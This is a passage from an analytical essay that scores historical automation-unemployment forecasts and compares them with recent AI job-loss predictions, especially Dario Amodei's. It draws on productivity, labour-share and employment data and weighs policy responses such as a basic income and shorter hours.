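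Simon's forecast was too high. In 1986 the average family had 74% of the income he had forecast, and in 2006 it had 44%. Without the correction for inflation, his forecast would seem far too cautious, because average family income passed $14,000 in the 1970s. The consumer price index probably overstates inflation in these years, and the income figures leave out employers' spending on health insurance. Correcting for both would narrow the gap but not close it.

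Growing inequality explains only a small part of the shortfall. In 2006 the median family's income was about $116,000 below Simon's forecast. The average was about $97,000 below the forecast, and the median was $19,000 below the average.

Other forecasts were less accurate. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay of February 1966, reported an estimate that by 2000 even families without work would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars, with government benefits. That is about $160,000 to $210,000 in 2000 dollars, or three to four times the median family income that year. The essay also quoted John Fisher of Tempo, General Electric's think tank, who expected that by 1984 people would study for the first third of their lives, work for the second and enjoy the fruits of their labour in the last, because, he said, there "just won't be enough work to go around".

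Forecasts with wider ranges did better. In a 1967 article in *Toward the Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that specialised in forecasting, placed the United States of 2000 in a group of countries with incomes of about $4,000 to $16,000 a head. American output per head in 2000 was roughly $7,000 to $8,000 in mid-1960s prices, which is within their range. But the top of the range was four times the bottom, which made the forecast hard to get wrong.

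Simon and the Ad Hoc Committee both assumed that the high growth of the postwar years was normal, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. Simon thought that growth of 3.5% a year would make families rich, while the committee thought that growth at that pace or faster would leave many of them without work. Their shared error made the committee's predicted disaster look closer than it was and led Simon to overestimate the country's ability to pay to address its problems.

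### The short working week

Forecasts of very short working hours are older than computers. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to work about 15 hours a week by 2030. Full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice that, 35 to 42 hours a week, according to *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024).

In 1950 the Associated Press suggested that by 2000 the legal working week might be 35 or even 20 hours, according to Newser's *When did Americans stop dreaming of leisure time*. A North Carolina newspaper article of November 1967, reprinted in Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020*, warned that so much free time would lead to "boredom, idleness, immorality, and increased personal violence". Both forecasts of hours were wrong. The legal standard is still 40 hours, and the average week in private employment in 2020, including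 part-time jobs, was about 34.

The most often repeated forecast, attributed to a Senate subcommittee in 1965, is a 22-hour week by 1985 and a 14-hour week by 2000. The 22-hour figure comes from Juanita Kreps, a Duke University economist who later became Secretary of Commerce. She calculated it with Joseph Spengler in a study for the Automation Commission and presented it at a June 1967 hearing, recorded in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Retirement and the Individual*.

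Kreps calculated the most free time Americans could gain from economic growth without output per head falling below its 1965 level. She started from projections that total output would grow by just over 4% a year and the population by 1.5%, which would raise output per head from $3,181 in 1965 to about $5,800 in 1985. If Americans kept output per head at $3,181 and took all the growth as free time, they could work 22 hours a week, work 27 weeks a year, or retire at 38. She wrote that it was "of course, not likely" that they would do any of these. She thought it more plausible that they would take a third of the growth as free time, and in one version of that scenario the working week was still 37½ hours in 1980.

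Her 22-hour figure is therefore not a forecast and gets no score. The growth assumed in calculating it was also too high. Output per head rose by about 55% from 1965 to 1985, not 82%.

The source of the 14-hour week figure remains untraced. Kreps's table ends in 1985, but if output per head had kept growing at the same rate until 2000, the same calculation would give 40 / 2.86, or almost exactly 14 hours. Somebody may have extended her table and dropped her warning, but this is a guess.

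Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) forecast a fall in working hours, with figures quoted in Veal's *The Elusive Leisure Society* (2009). Full-time American workers were then working about 2,000 hours a year. Kahn and Wiener calculated that this would fall to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000 if postwar trends continued. They thought people would probably start taking more of their rising productivity as leisure, which could bring hours below 1,500 or even 1,000. One of their scenarios had 1,600 hours, and another, for a "leisure-oriented" society, had 1,100 hours spread over 147 working days.

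Americans worked about 1,800 hours on average in 2000, as Kahn and Wiener's extrapolation had predicted, without the shift toward leisure they had called probable. They had observed that people took very little of the postwar productivity gains as leisure, and Veal points out that they gave no reason to expect this to change.

### Why hours stopped falling

The decline in working hours had slowed before most of these forecasts appeared. According to the Commission's report, the average worker's year fell from 2,662 hours in 1909 to 2,175 in 1947 and 2,013 in 1958. By 1964 it was 1,999, a drop of only 14 hours in six years. Some of the slowdown reflects the recession of 1958, when employers cut overtime.

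President Johnson had asked the Commission to consider how long people should work. Its members spent many hours on the question but reported that they could not agree on any useful recommendation. Their forecast of a "slow and irregular decline" in working hours was right. According to Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014), average hours fell from about 1,800 a year in 1972 to 1,700 in 2011, half as fast as between 1953 and 1972.

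Veal suggests that slower productivity growth may explain why the short hours Kahn and Wiener forecast never arrived, because there was less growth to take as free time. This can only be part of the answer. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith noted in 1967 that the average week in industry had hardly changed in 30 years, while real weekly earnings had nearly doubled. Even the slower growth that followed would have allowed much shorter hours. The Angry Bear blog post *May Day* calculates that if workers had taken 40% of the actual productivity gains as free time, the United States would have reached a 32-hour week by around 1990.

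Many economists think that people preferred more money to more time off. A higher wage makes workers richer, so they can afford more time off, but it also raises the pay they lose by taking an hour off. If the two effects balance, hours don't change when wages rise. Burck, a Fortune writer, made the related argument in 1970 that people would use the time saved in making goods to provide one another with more services.

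In the rival "work-and-spend" account, employers set the hours and hand out productivity gains as pay. Workers get used to the extra income and don't want to give it up. American employers also have a reason to prefer fewer people working longer hours, because health insurance and training cost the same per employee regardless of hours. United Nations University's *Is There Public Support for Escaping Work-and-Spend?* explains that surveys cannot settle the dispute, because both accounts predict that most people will say they are content with their present hours and income.

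Naked Capitalism's *Getting Out of the Rat Race* (2022) examines why hours have fallen so little since the early 1980s and why they vary so much among rich countries. Germans work about 1,340 hours a year and Americans about 1,800, although both have access to the same machines. This suggests that technology determines how much time off is possible, while laws, taxes and customs strongly influence how much people take. The economist Edward Prescott attributed most of the difference to European taxes, whereas Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote gave more weight to unions and regulation.

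Americans also took free time in the form of longer schooling and retirement. Kreps noted that a boy born in 1960 could expect to spend 25 years of his life outside work, compared with 16 for a boy born in 1900. Kreps doubted that early retirement was the best use of this time and would have preferred to spend it on education.

### Labour's share and the guaranteed income

The Ad Hoc Committee expected machines to take a growing share of what the country produced. The usual measure is labour's share of income, the part paid to workers as wages and benefits. It stays constant when hourly pay grows as fast as the value of an hour's output.

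Labour's share of American business output stayed between about 60% and 66% from 1947 to 2000. It then fell to about 54% by late 2025, the lowest since the series began. The committee was therefore wrong about its own time, and the decline it described came nearly 40 years later. Automation is one possible cause, along with imports, weaker unions, the growth of very large firms, and the way statisticians divide self-employed people's income between pay and profit.

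The committee proposed replacing unemployment insurance and welfare with an adequate income for everyone as a right. Life (1964) instead called for wider ownership, arguing in an editorial that if machines were going to take people's jobs, people should buy the machines. Employee share ownership later became more common, but few workers own enough shares to live on the dividends.

The Commission asked Congress to study a minimum income allowance, or negative income tax, an idea that the economists Milton Friedman and James Tobin had both supported. Under the existing rules, a family on welfare lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar it earned. A negative income tax would reduce the benefit by only part of each dollar earned. For example, with a guaranteed minimum of $3,000 and a reduction of 50 cents per dollar earned, a family earning $2,000 would receive a $2,000 allowance, for a total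 income of $4,000. The allowance would end once the family earned $6,000.

The Commission cited costs from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the minimum income. Its reasons were quite different from the Ad Hoc Committee's. It wrote that its concern was "economic progress, not fear of technological change", and it wanted to help both people who could not work and poor families with jobs. Someone can therefore doubt that machines will cause mass unemployment and still favour a guaranteed income.

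President Nixon proposed a form of guaranteed income in 1969. The House passed it, but the Senate did not. In government trials between 1968 and 1982, husbands who received such payments worked roughly 5% fewer hours, and wives and single mothers cut their hours by more. In 1975 Congress created a similar tax credit that pays only people with earnings.

### The AI productivity figures

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at a yearly rate of 3.6%, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The 3.6% rate is almost the same as the one the Ad Hoc Committee cited in 1964, and a single quarter is even weaker evidence than three years. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity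 up 2.1 percent*, so the previous three quarters must have averaged about 1.6%.

Growth of 2.1% is above the 1.5% of 2007–2019 but below the average for 1947–1973. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Most of the money for data centres goes on imports. Both estimates measure the effect of spending, not of firms producing more with AI.

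Slow productivity growth now does not rule out fast growth later. Robert Solow, who had served on the Automation Commission, wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." From about 1995 to 2004, output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year, and economists gave computers much of the credit. Still, the 2026 figures suggest AI has not yet replaced labour on a large scale across the economy.

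Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity over the next decade differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.66% over ten years to total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for ten years. Added to the 2007–2019 rate, that would return growth to about 3% a year, which Simon's generation thought normal.

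Others expect unprecedented change. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could plausibly make world output grow by 30% a year, which would double it in less than three years. In 2025 Amodei described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no jobs. If unemployment took five years to reach that level, the Commission's unemployment rule implies that output per hour would have to grow by about 13% a year, six times the current rate. Growth that fast would be obvious in the productivity figures within a year or two.

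### Who would get the gains from AI

In the third quarter of 2026, unit labour costs, the pay for each unit of output, fell at a yearly rate of 0.7%. Output per hour grew by 3.6%, so hourly pay must have grown by about 2.9%. If businesses raised their prices at all, labour's share of income fell. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but the share had been falling for 25 years.

Dean Baker, an economist who doubts that AI will bring a productivity boom, argues in *On the Money* (2026) that this is a result of policy. He points out that productivity growth of about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973 brought large wage gains to most Americans. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with 6% now. If the federal minimum wage had kept rising with productivity since 1968, it would be nearly $28 an hour instead of $7.25.

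The postwar record supports his claim that fast growth and rising pay can go together. The $28 figure is less convincing as a proposal, because it is above the current median wage, and employers would probably not keep everyone whose pay they had to raise that much. Postwar machines also needed many operators, which gave unions bargaining power. If AI needs fewer people, unions would have less power to stop a firm from replacing its staff.

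Baker also proposes a shorter week, noting that 150 million jobs at 40 hours equal 300 million at 20. The arithmetic is right, but halving everyone's hours also halves their weekly pay unless hourly pay doubles. At the Commission's 3% a year, output per hour takes about 24 years to double. Moving to a 32-hour week without cutting weekly pay requires only a 25% rise in hourly pay, which would take less than eight years at 3% and almost eleven at the current 2.1%, if workers took all of the gain as free time.

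Supporters of a universal basic income want the government to share out the gains in cash. In the largest recent American trial, which Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group who received $50 a month.

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output. The Commission's most expensive proposal would have cost less than 3% of output, because it paid only people with low incomes. An extra percentage point of growth a year would raise output by a tenth in ten years, enough to pay for the basic income if the government collected the whole gain in tax. Furman's 0.6% comes to less than $200 billion.

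## The argument that this time is different

Many supporters of a basic income fear that AI will leave large numbers of people unable to earn a living. After the automation of the 1950s and 1960s, most displaced workers, or at least the young people who came after them, found other jobs. Anyone who expects AI to cause lasting mass unemployment has to explain why that would not happen again. The usual explanation runs as follows:

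1. Earlier machines replaced some human abilities and left others, and people moved to work that needed the others.
2. AI replaces the abilities that people would move to.
3. AI improves faster than people can retrain.
4. Employment will therefore not recover as it did before.

Dario Amodei makes this argument in full in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei accepts that economies have always created new jobs, but "would bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* explains the three reasons he gives besides AI's speed. First, people who lose jobs in finance usually move into consulting, management or law, which need similar abilities, but AI is learning all of these at once. Second, AI is climbing the scale of ability, as it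 did in coding, so it may displace less able people in every occupation. Third, earlier machines needed someone to load them, supervise them or handle exceptions, whereas AI developers can find where a model fails and train it on those failures.

The economist Anton Korinek thinks labour may become "optional for the economy" if researchers build artificial general intelligence, according to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey of opinion for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Senator Bernie Sanders's office has estimated that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. Robert Reich, a former Labor Secretary, writes in *Office Hours* (2026) that he expects AI to create some jobs but thinks it is arriving too quickly for the past to be a guide.

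### The same argument before AI

Wiener argued in his 1948 book *Cybernetics* that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. He thought a person of mediocre attainments or less would then have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". This is close to Amodei's point about ability, except that Wiener thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the change.

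The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution also believed that the machines of its day were fundamentally different from earlier ones. It argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would need "progressively less human labor", in a passage quoted in Brookings' *For the last time robots do not cause unemployment*. According to the 1965 lecture published by Chicago Booth, this frightened people because earlier machines had created jobs for attendants, but a machine that could sense changes and adjust itself would presumably need none. Workers told interviewers that they feared "automation" but not "mechanization".

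The claim about speed is older still. In 1930 Keynes wrote that technical efficiency was increasing "faster than we can deal with the problem of labour absorption" (quoted in Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015, *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*), though he expected the trouble to pass. In the 1960s people pointed to the shrinking time between an invention and its first product.

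None of this refutes the argument. Its premises are about machines, which have changed since 1964, so a premise that was false then may be true now.

### Which abilities machines leave to people

The committee overestimated the machines of 1964. In January 1965 the journalist Charles Silberman wrote that ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process and none was in prospect. The New York Review of Books quoted him and added that the Department of Labor saw no likelihood of computerisation in 16 of the 36 largest industries during the coming decade. People moved into jobs that involved reading, writing, dealing with customers and caring for children or patients, little of which machines could do at the time.

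Even so, not every worker displaced by earlier machines found work as good. Tawil notes that the pay and employment of hand-weavers fell sharply when mechanised looms spread in the early nineteenth century. The premise holds for the workforce over several decades but not for many individual workers.

Today's AI can do much of the office work that people moved into after the 1960s. OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which took professionals an average of seven hours each. On a sample of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. Evidence of what AI cannot do goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, Tawil cited the Remote Labor Index against the pessimists because the best agent succeeded on only 4.17% of the index's freelance projects. By November, the best agent succeeded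 on 41.3%.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argues that AI's abilities are still too uneven to replace whole jobs. In July 2026 he reported that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any job on the Labor Department's list, and that people got better results from it when they knew their field well (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). His figures describe how people use Claude, and it may be able to do much more than they use it for.

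Manual work is the main alternative left for workers whom AI displaces. Amodei has written that he is not sure how safe it is, but robots still struggle to work in ordinary houses. In the 1960s people left farms and factories for offices, and displaced workers might now have to move the other way, into hospitals, kitchens and building sites. An analyst who becomes a care assistant still has a job but probably earns much less. AI could therefore replace enough abilities to lower many people's pay without raising unemployment much.

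### Whether people can move fast enough

An occupation can shrink slowly without anyone losing a job. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of them retire each year, and employers need not replace them. American farm employment fell only a little faster than that, by about 3% a year between 1947 and 1964. The number of coal miners fell by about 8% a year between 1947 and 1954, and Appalachia was still suffering a decade later. Halving entry-level white-collar jobs in five years would mean a fall of 13% a year.

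Most people soon leave entry-level jobs, so many who hold one today would have moved on before it disappeared. The loss would fall mainly on students, who have to choose a subject years before they look for work. Someone who began a four-year degree in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, graduated in 2026 into a job market where AI agents can finish a day's programming on their own.

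The premise about speed was false in the 1960s. Inventions may have reached the market sooner, but firms still took years to install them. Part of the premise is now true, because AI's abilities are improving much faster than people can retrain. However, firms' use of AI has spread at about the pace that Mansfield measured for locomotives and mining machines.

Amodei concedes that some firms will take years to adopt AI. He says he allowed up to five years for this reason, although he expects AI that could do most or all jobs much sooner. According to Ojha, he also expects start-ups to displace firms that are slow to adopt AI. If he is right, new companies with very few employees should soon be taking enough customers from older ones to show up in business statistics. People who expect slower change point to electricity, because factory owners took more than forty years to redesign their buildings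 to make the most of it.

### Whether the recovery would fail

Even if AI takes over most office tasks quickly, employment could recover if demand for the remaining human tasks grows enough. Amodei made this argument himself in May 2026, when he said that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10%, which would expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. He drew on the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay about his remark, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and spends the time on clients' aims and strategy. The service gets better and cheaper, so people may buy more of it.

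If each lawyer can do ten times as much work, clients must want ten times as much for all the lawyers to keep their jobs. If clients want only four times as much, six lawyers in ten would lose their jobs. A firm can also grow by making new things, and Tawil cites a study in which Finnish firms that bought automated equipment between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%. But some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors that did not buy the equipment.

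Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that a system under unusual strain may behave in unusual ways (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). Cheaper legal advice takes time to attract new customers, and AI may learn the last 10% of the job before that happens. Nobody yet knows how strongly customers will respond to lower prices or how long people will keep the last 10%. The argument holds only if both answers are bad for workers, and this is its least certain part.

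### What past false alarms can show

The opposite argument is that people have feared machines many times, the fears were always wrong, and so they are probably wrong again. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in 2024 that history and economic data "give reasons for optimism". In *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, Pethokoukis (2026) suggested that the 1960s may have a lesson for people who worry about automation. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" and concludes from it that technology makes lives better. The investor Marc Andreessen goes furthest, writing that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

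The 1960s do not fit well with Pethokoukis's view that then, as now, there was a combination of "low unemployment and spiking fears about automation". The alarm peaked when unemployment was 7.1%, the committee wrote its memorandum when the rate was still above 5%, and people lost interest once it fell below 4%. Leontief's 1983 warning also came after a deep recession. Unemployment was high again when Hern (2013), in *The new industrial revolution*, told readers of the New Statesman that this time was different from the nineteenth century and the 1960s. In each case people were partly explaining unemployment that already existed. Because there is no slump today, pessimists cannot be mistaking one for automation, but they also have no rise in unemployment to explain.

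Past alarms also provide fewer separate cases than a long list of them suggests. Those of the 1960s, 1983 and 2013 were all about computers, at different stages. If they count as one case, there are three in total. The other two are the textile machines of the early nineteenth century and the electrified factories of the 1920s, when Labor Secretary James Davis asked in 1927 whether machinery would cause "chronic and increasing unemployment" (ITIF, 2018).

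The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a rough estimate of the chance that an alarm is true after a run of false ones. After *n* failures and no successes, and with no other evidence, the chance that the next case succeeds is 1 / (n + 2). Ten false alarms, one for each decade from the 1920s to the 2010s, would put the chance that the present alarm is true at about 8%, and three would put it at 20%. Neither figure is small enough to justify ignoring a warning of mass unemployment.

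Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are alike, which the two sides dispute. England's working horses survived some seventy years of railways, which left short journeys to them. In 1901, anyone who had predicted the horses' end would have looked foolish, but petrol engines soon took over the short journeys too.

The failure of past automation alarms doesn't help us decide whether AI is an ordinary machine or the first that can replace people at nearly everything. People who hold either view would have expected those alarms to fail, since even on the second view earlier machines could not replace people so broadly. The failures do show that worried experts are unreliable forecasters, who tended to overestimate how fast firms would adopt machines and to forget that people buy more of a good when it gets cheaper. A good reason to believe the present warning would have to come from evidence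 about AI and hiring, not from the reputation of the people giving it.

The past alarms were not completely wrong either. Six years after Davis asked his question, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, though the cause was a collapse in spending.

### The case that institutions decide

Some economists, drawing on the same history, think both sides pay too much attention to technology. According to Brookings, the median working-age man's earnings rose by about a third between 1964 and 2007, mostly in the 1960s, while women's more than doubled after 1969. Unemployment was no higher than 5% in 2007. These figures are more reassuring about jobs than about men's pay, because output per hour rose by roughly 140% over the same period.

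Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, blame deliberate policy for most workers' slow pay growth. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they argue that employers gained too much power as unions declined and the minimum wage lost value, and that people invoke technology as a distraction from this. Baker offers Canada as a test because its economy and culture are much like those of the United States, but its unions have not declined in the same way over the past 50 years. He would copy Canada's rule that an arbitrator settles a new union's first contract if the employer will not agree to one.

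The comparison with Canada is good evidence that the decline of American unions was not inevitable. It is less informative about AI, because unions bargain for people who already have jobs, and so far employers seem to be using AI mainly as a reason to hire fewer young people. The next few years could provide a better test, since firms in both countries can buy the same AI models. If young Canadians in exposed occupations fare as badly as young Americans, bargaining power is not protecting them.

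### Scoring Amodei's forecast

Amodei's best-known forecast comes from an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025. The reporters paraphrased him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years, which puts the deadline at the end of May 2030.

The forecast is more complete than most from the 1950s and 1960s. It gives two outcomes, an amount for each and a date. The article also describes how this would happen. Employers would stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their remaining staff with AI agents. Amodei attached no condition to the forecast, but he hoped the warning would make governments and companies prepare. If they prepared and the crisis never came, his defenders would have to show that the preparations had prevented it.

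The main weakness of Amodei's forecast is the word "could". He gave no probability, so taken literally, no outcome could prove him wrong. But in January 2026 he called the claim about entry-level jobs "my prediction", so it is fair to hold him to it. He also said then that the jobs would be "disrupted", which is milder than "wiped out" because a job can change a great deal without disappearing.

The two outcomes need separate scores, because losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would probably not produce 10% unemployment. The American labour force is about 170 million, so a rise from 4% to 10% would add about ten million unemployed people. Halving entry-level white-collar jobs would add that many only if there were 20 million such jobs, about a fifth of all white-collar jobs, and nobody who lost one found other work. Otherwise, unemployment would reach 10% only if AI also displaced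 experienced workers or falling spending destroyed other jobs.

#### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's tone has changed several times. In May 2026 he said the remaining 10% of a job could expand. Lichtenberg suggests he had either changed his mind or found it useful to sound more optimistic while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. A month later he was gloomier again, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, and that the pace of AI might overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. He seems to have added a more hopeful scenario in May without dropping the other one.

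His company is more cautious about numbers. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) accepts that AI may make some displacement unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much". In September the company published three possible levels of disruption, which Jassem (2026) reported in an article for The National on how AI might eliminate a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years. Losing a fifth of all white-collar jobs would mean about 20 million lost jobs, enough to raise unemployment to roughly 16% if nobody found other work. But these scenarios describe what might happen, so they are not scored for accuracy as forecasts are.

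In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) repeated the warning, now about "some" entry-level jobs. The five-year count should start in May 2025, because counting from the latest article would push back the deadline each time the warning is repeated.

Some critics say Amodei is advertising his product. John Snyder, who sold the automatic machinery he warned about, was in a similar position in the 1960s. A seller's interest is a reason to check the figures, but it does not make them wrong.

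#### What the data show so far

Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4.0% in November, so it has not begun to rise. But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 86,000, and the unemployment rate fell partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Baker told Xinhua that employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months, which most estimates suggest is enough to hold unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation.

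McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often give to Claude. But he found that employers had hired fewer young people in exposed jobs over the past year, which fits the first step of Amodei's mechanism. He also forecast that unemployment would not be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". That can be checked in July 2027, although he could attribute any rise to other causes.

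Both of Amodei's outcomes now require a sharp acceleration. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by about 5% relative to other jobs in the year to June 2026, and it would have to fall by about 15% a year after that to be down by half by May 2030. If the labour force does not grow, employment would have to shrink by 1.8% a year for unemployment to rise from 4% to 10% in three and a half years. If output grew by 2% a year over that period, output per hour would have to grow by almost 4% a year, nearly twice the current rate.

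#### What would count as a hit or a miss

Unemployment of 10% would not by itself prove Amodei right. The American rate has reached 10% three times since 1948, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020, for reasons unrelated to automation. About a fifth of all five-year periods since 1948 include at least one month at 10% or more. Based on that record alone, Amodei's unemployment forecast had about a one in five chance of seeming to come true. The end of the data centre boom, for example, could cause a recession that pushed unemployment to 10% even if AI had replaced few workers.

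Output and productivity would help distinguish the cases. In an ordinary recession, output falls and unemployment rises. If AI were replacing workers on the scale Amodei described, output would keep growing while employment fell.

| What happens by the end of May 2030 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unemployment reaches 10% while output grows and output per hour rises unusually fast | Right |
| Unemployment reaches 10% because output has fallen, with ordinary productivity growth | Right for a reason that failed |
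| Unemployment stays below 10% | Wrong, or right but late if AI pushes it there afterwards |
| Entry-level employment in exposed office jobs falls by roughly half relative to other jobs, and hiring stays low when interest rates fall | Right |
| Entry-level employment in those jobs falls by a quarter or less | Wrong, though the direction was right |

A fall of between a quarter and a half would be harder to judge. It would be a serious loss for young people, and Amodei would have been closer to the truth than those who expected no effect, even if his figure was too high.

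### Errors and insights that have come back

| | 1949–1966 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error: counting the jobs lost and leaving out the jobs gained | Snyder's 40,000 jobs a week | The estimate from Sanders's office of nearly 100 million jobs in ten years |
| Error: expecting employers to use a machine as soon as it works | Wiener's factories without employees | The claim reported by Axios that mid-level coders might be unnecessary before the end of 2025 |
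| Error: blaming machines for other causes of unemployment | Time's article on "The Automation Jobless", written during a recession | Blaming AI alone for graduates' poor job prospects, which were worsening before ChatGPT |
| Error: treating the past as proof | Eisenhower's remark that such fears had "always proved groundless" | Andreessen's claim that technology "never will" destroy jobs |
| Insight: firms can cut jobs by not hiring | Snyder's "silent firings" | The fall in hiring of young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found |
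| Insight: what a machine can do does not settle how people will use it | Simon's warning in 1960 | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on the slow pace of change in organisations |
| Insight: the number of new jobs a country needs depends on how fast its labour force grows | The Commission's rule for unemployment | Baker's comment to Xinhua on the November 2026 jobs figures |
| Insight: some people lose even when the country gains | Bell on older workers who would struggle to find suitable jobs | The banker Jamie Dimon's remark that life does not always improve in a town that loses its factory |
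| Insight: someone has to decide who gets the gains | Life's call for workers to own the machines | The Economic Policy Institute on workers' bargaining power |
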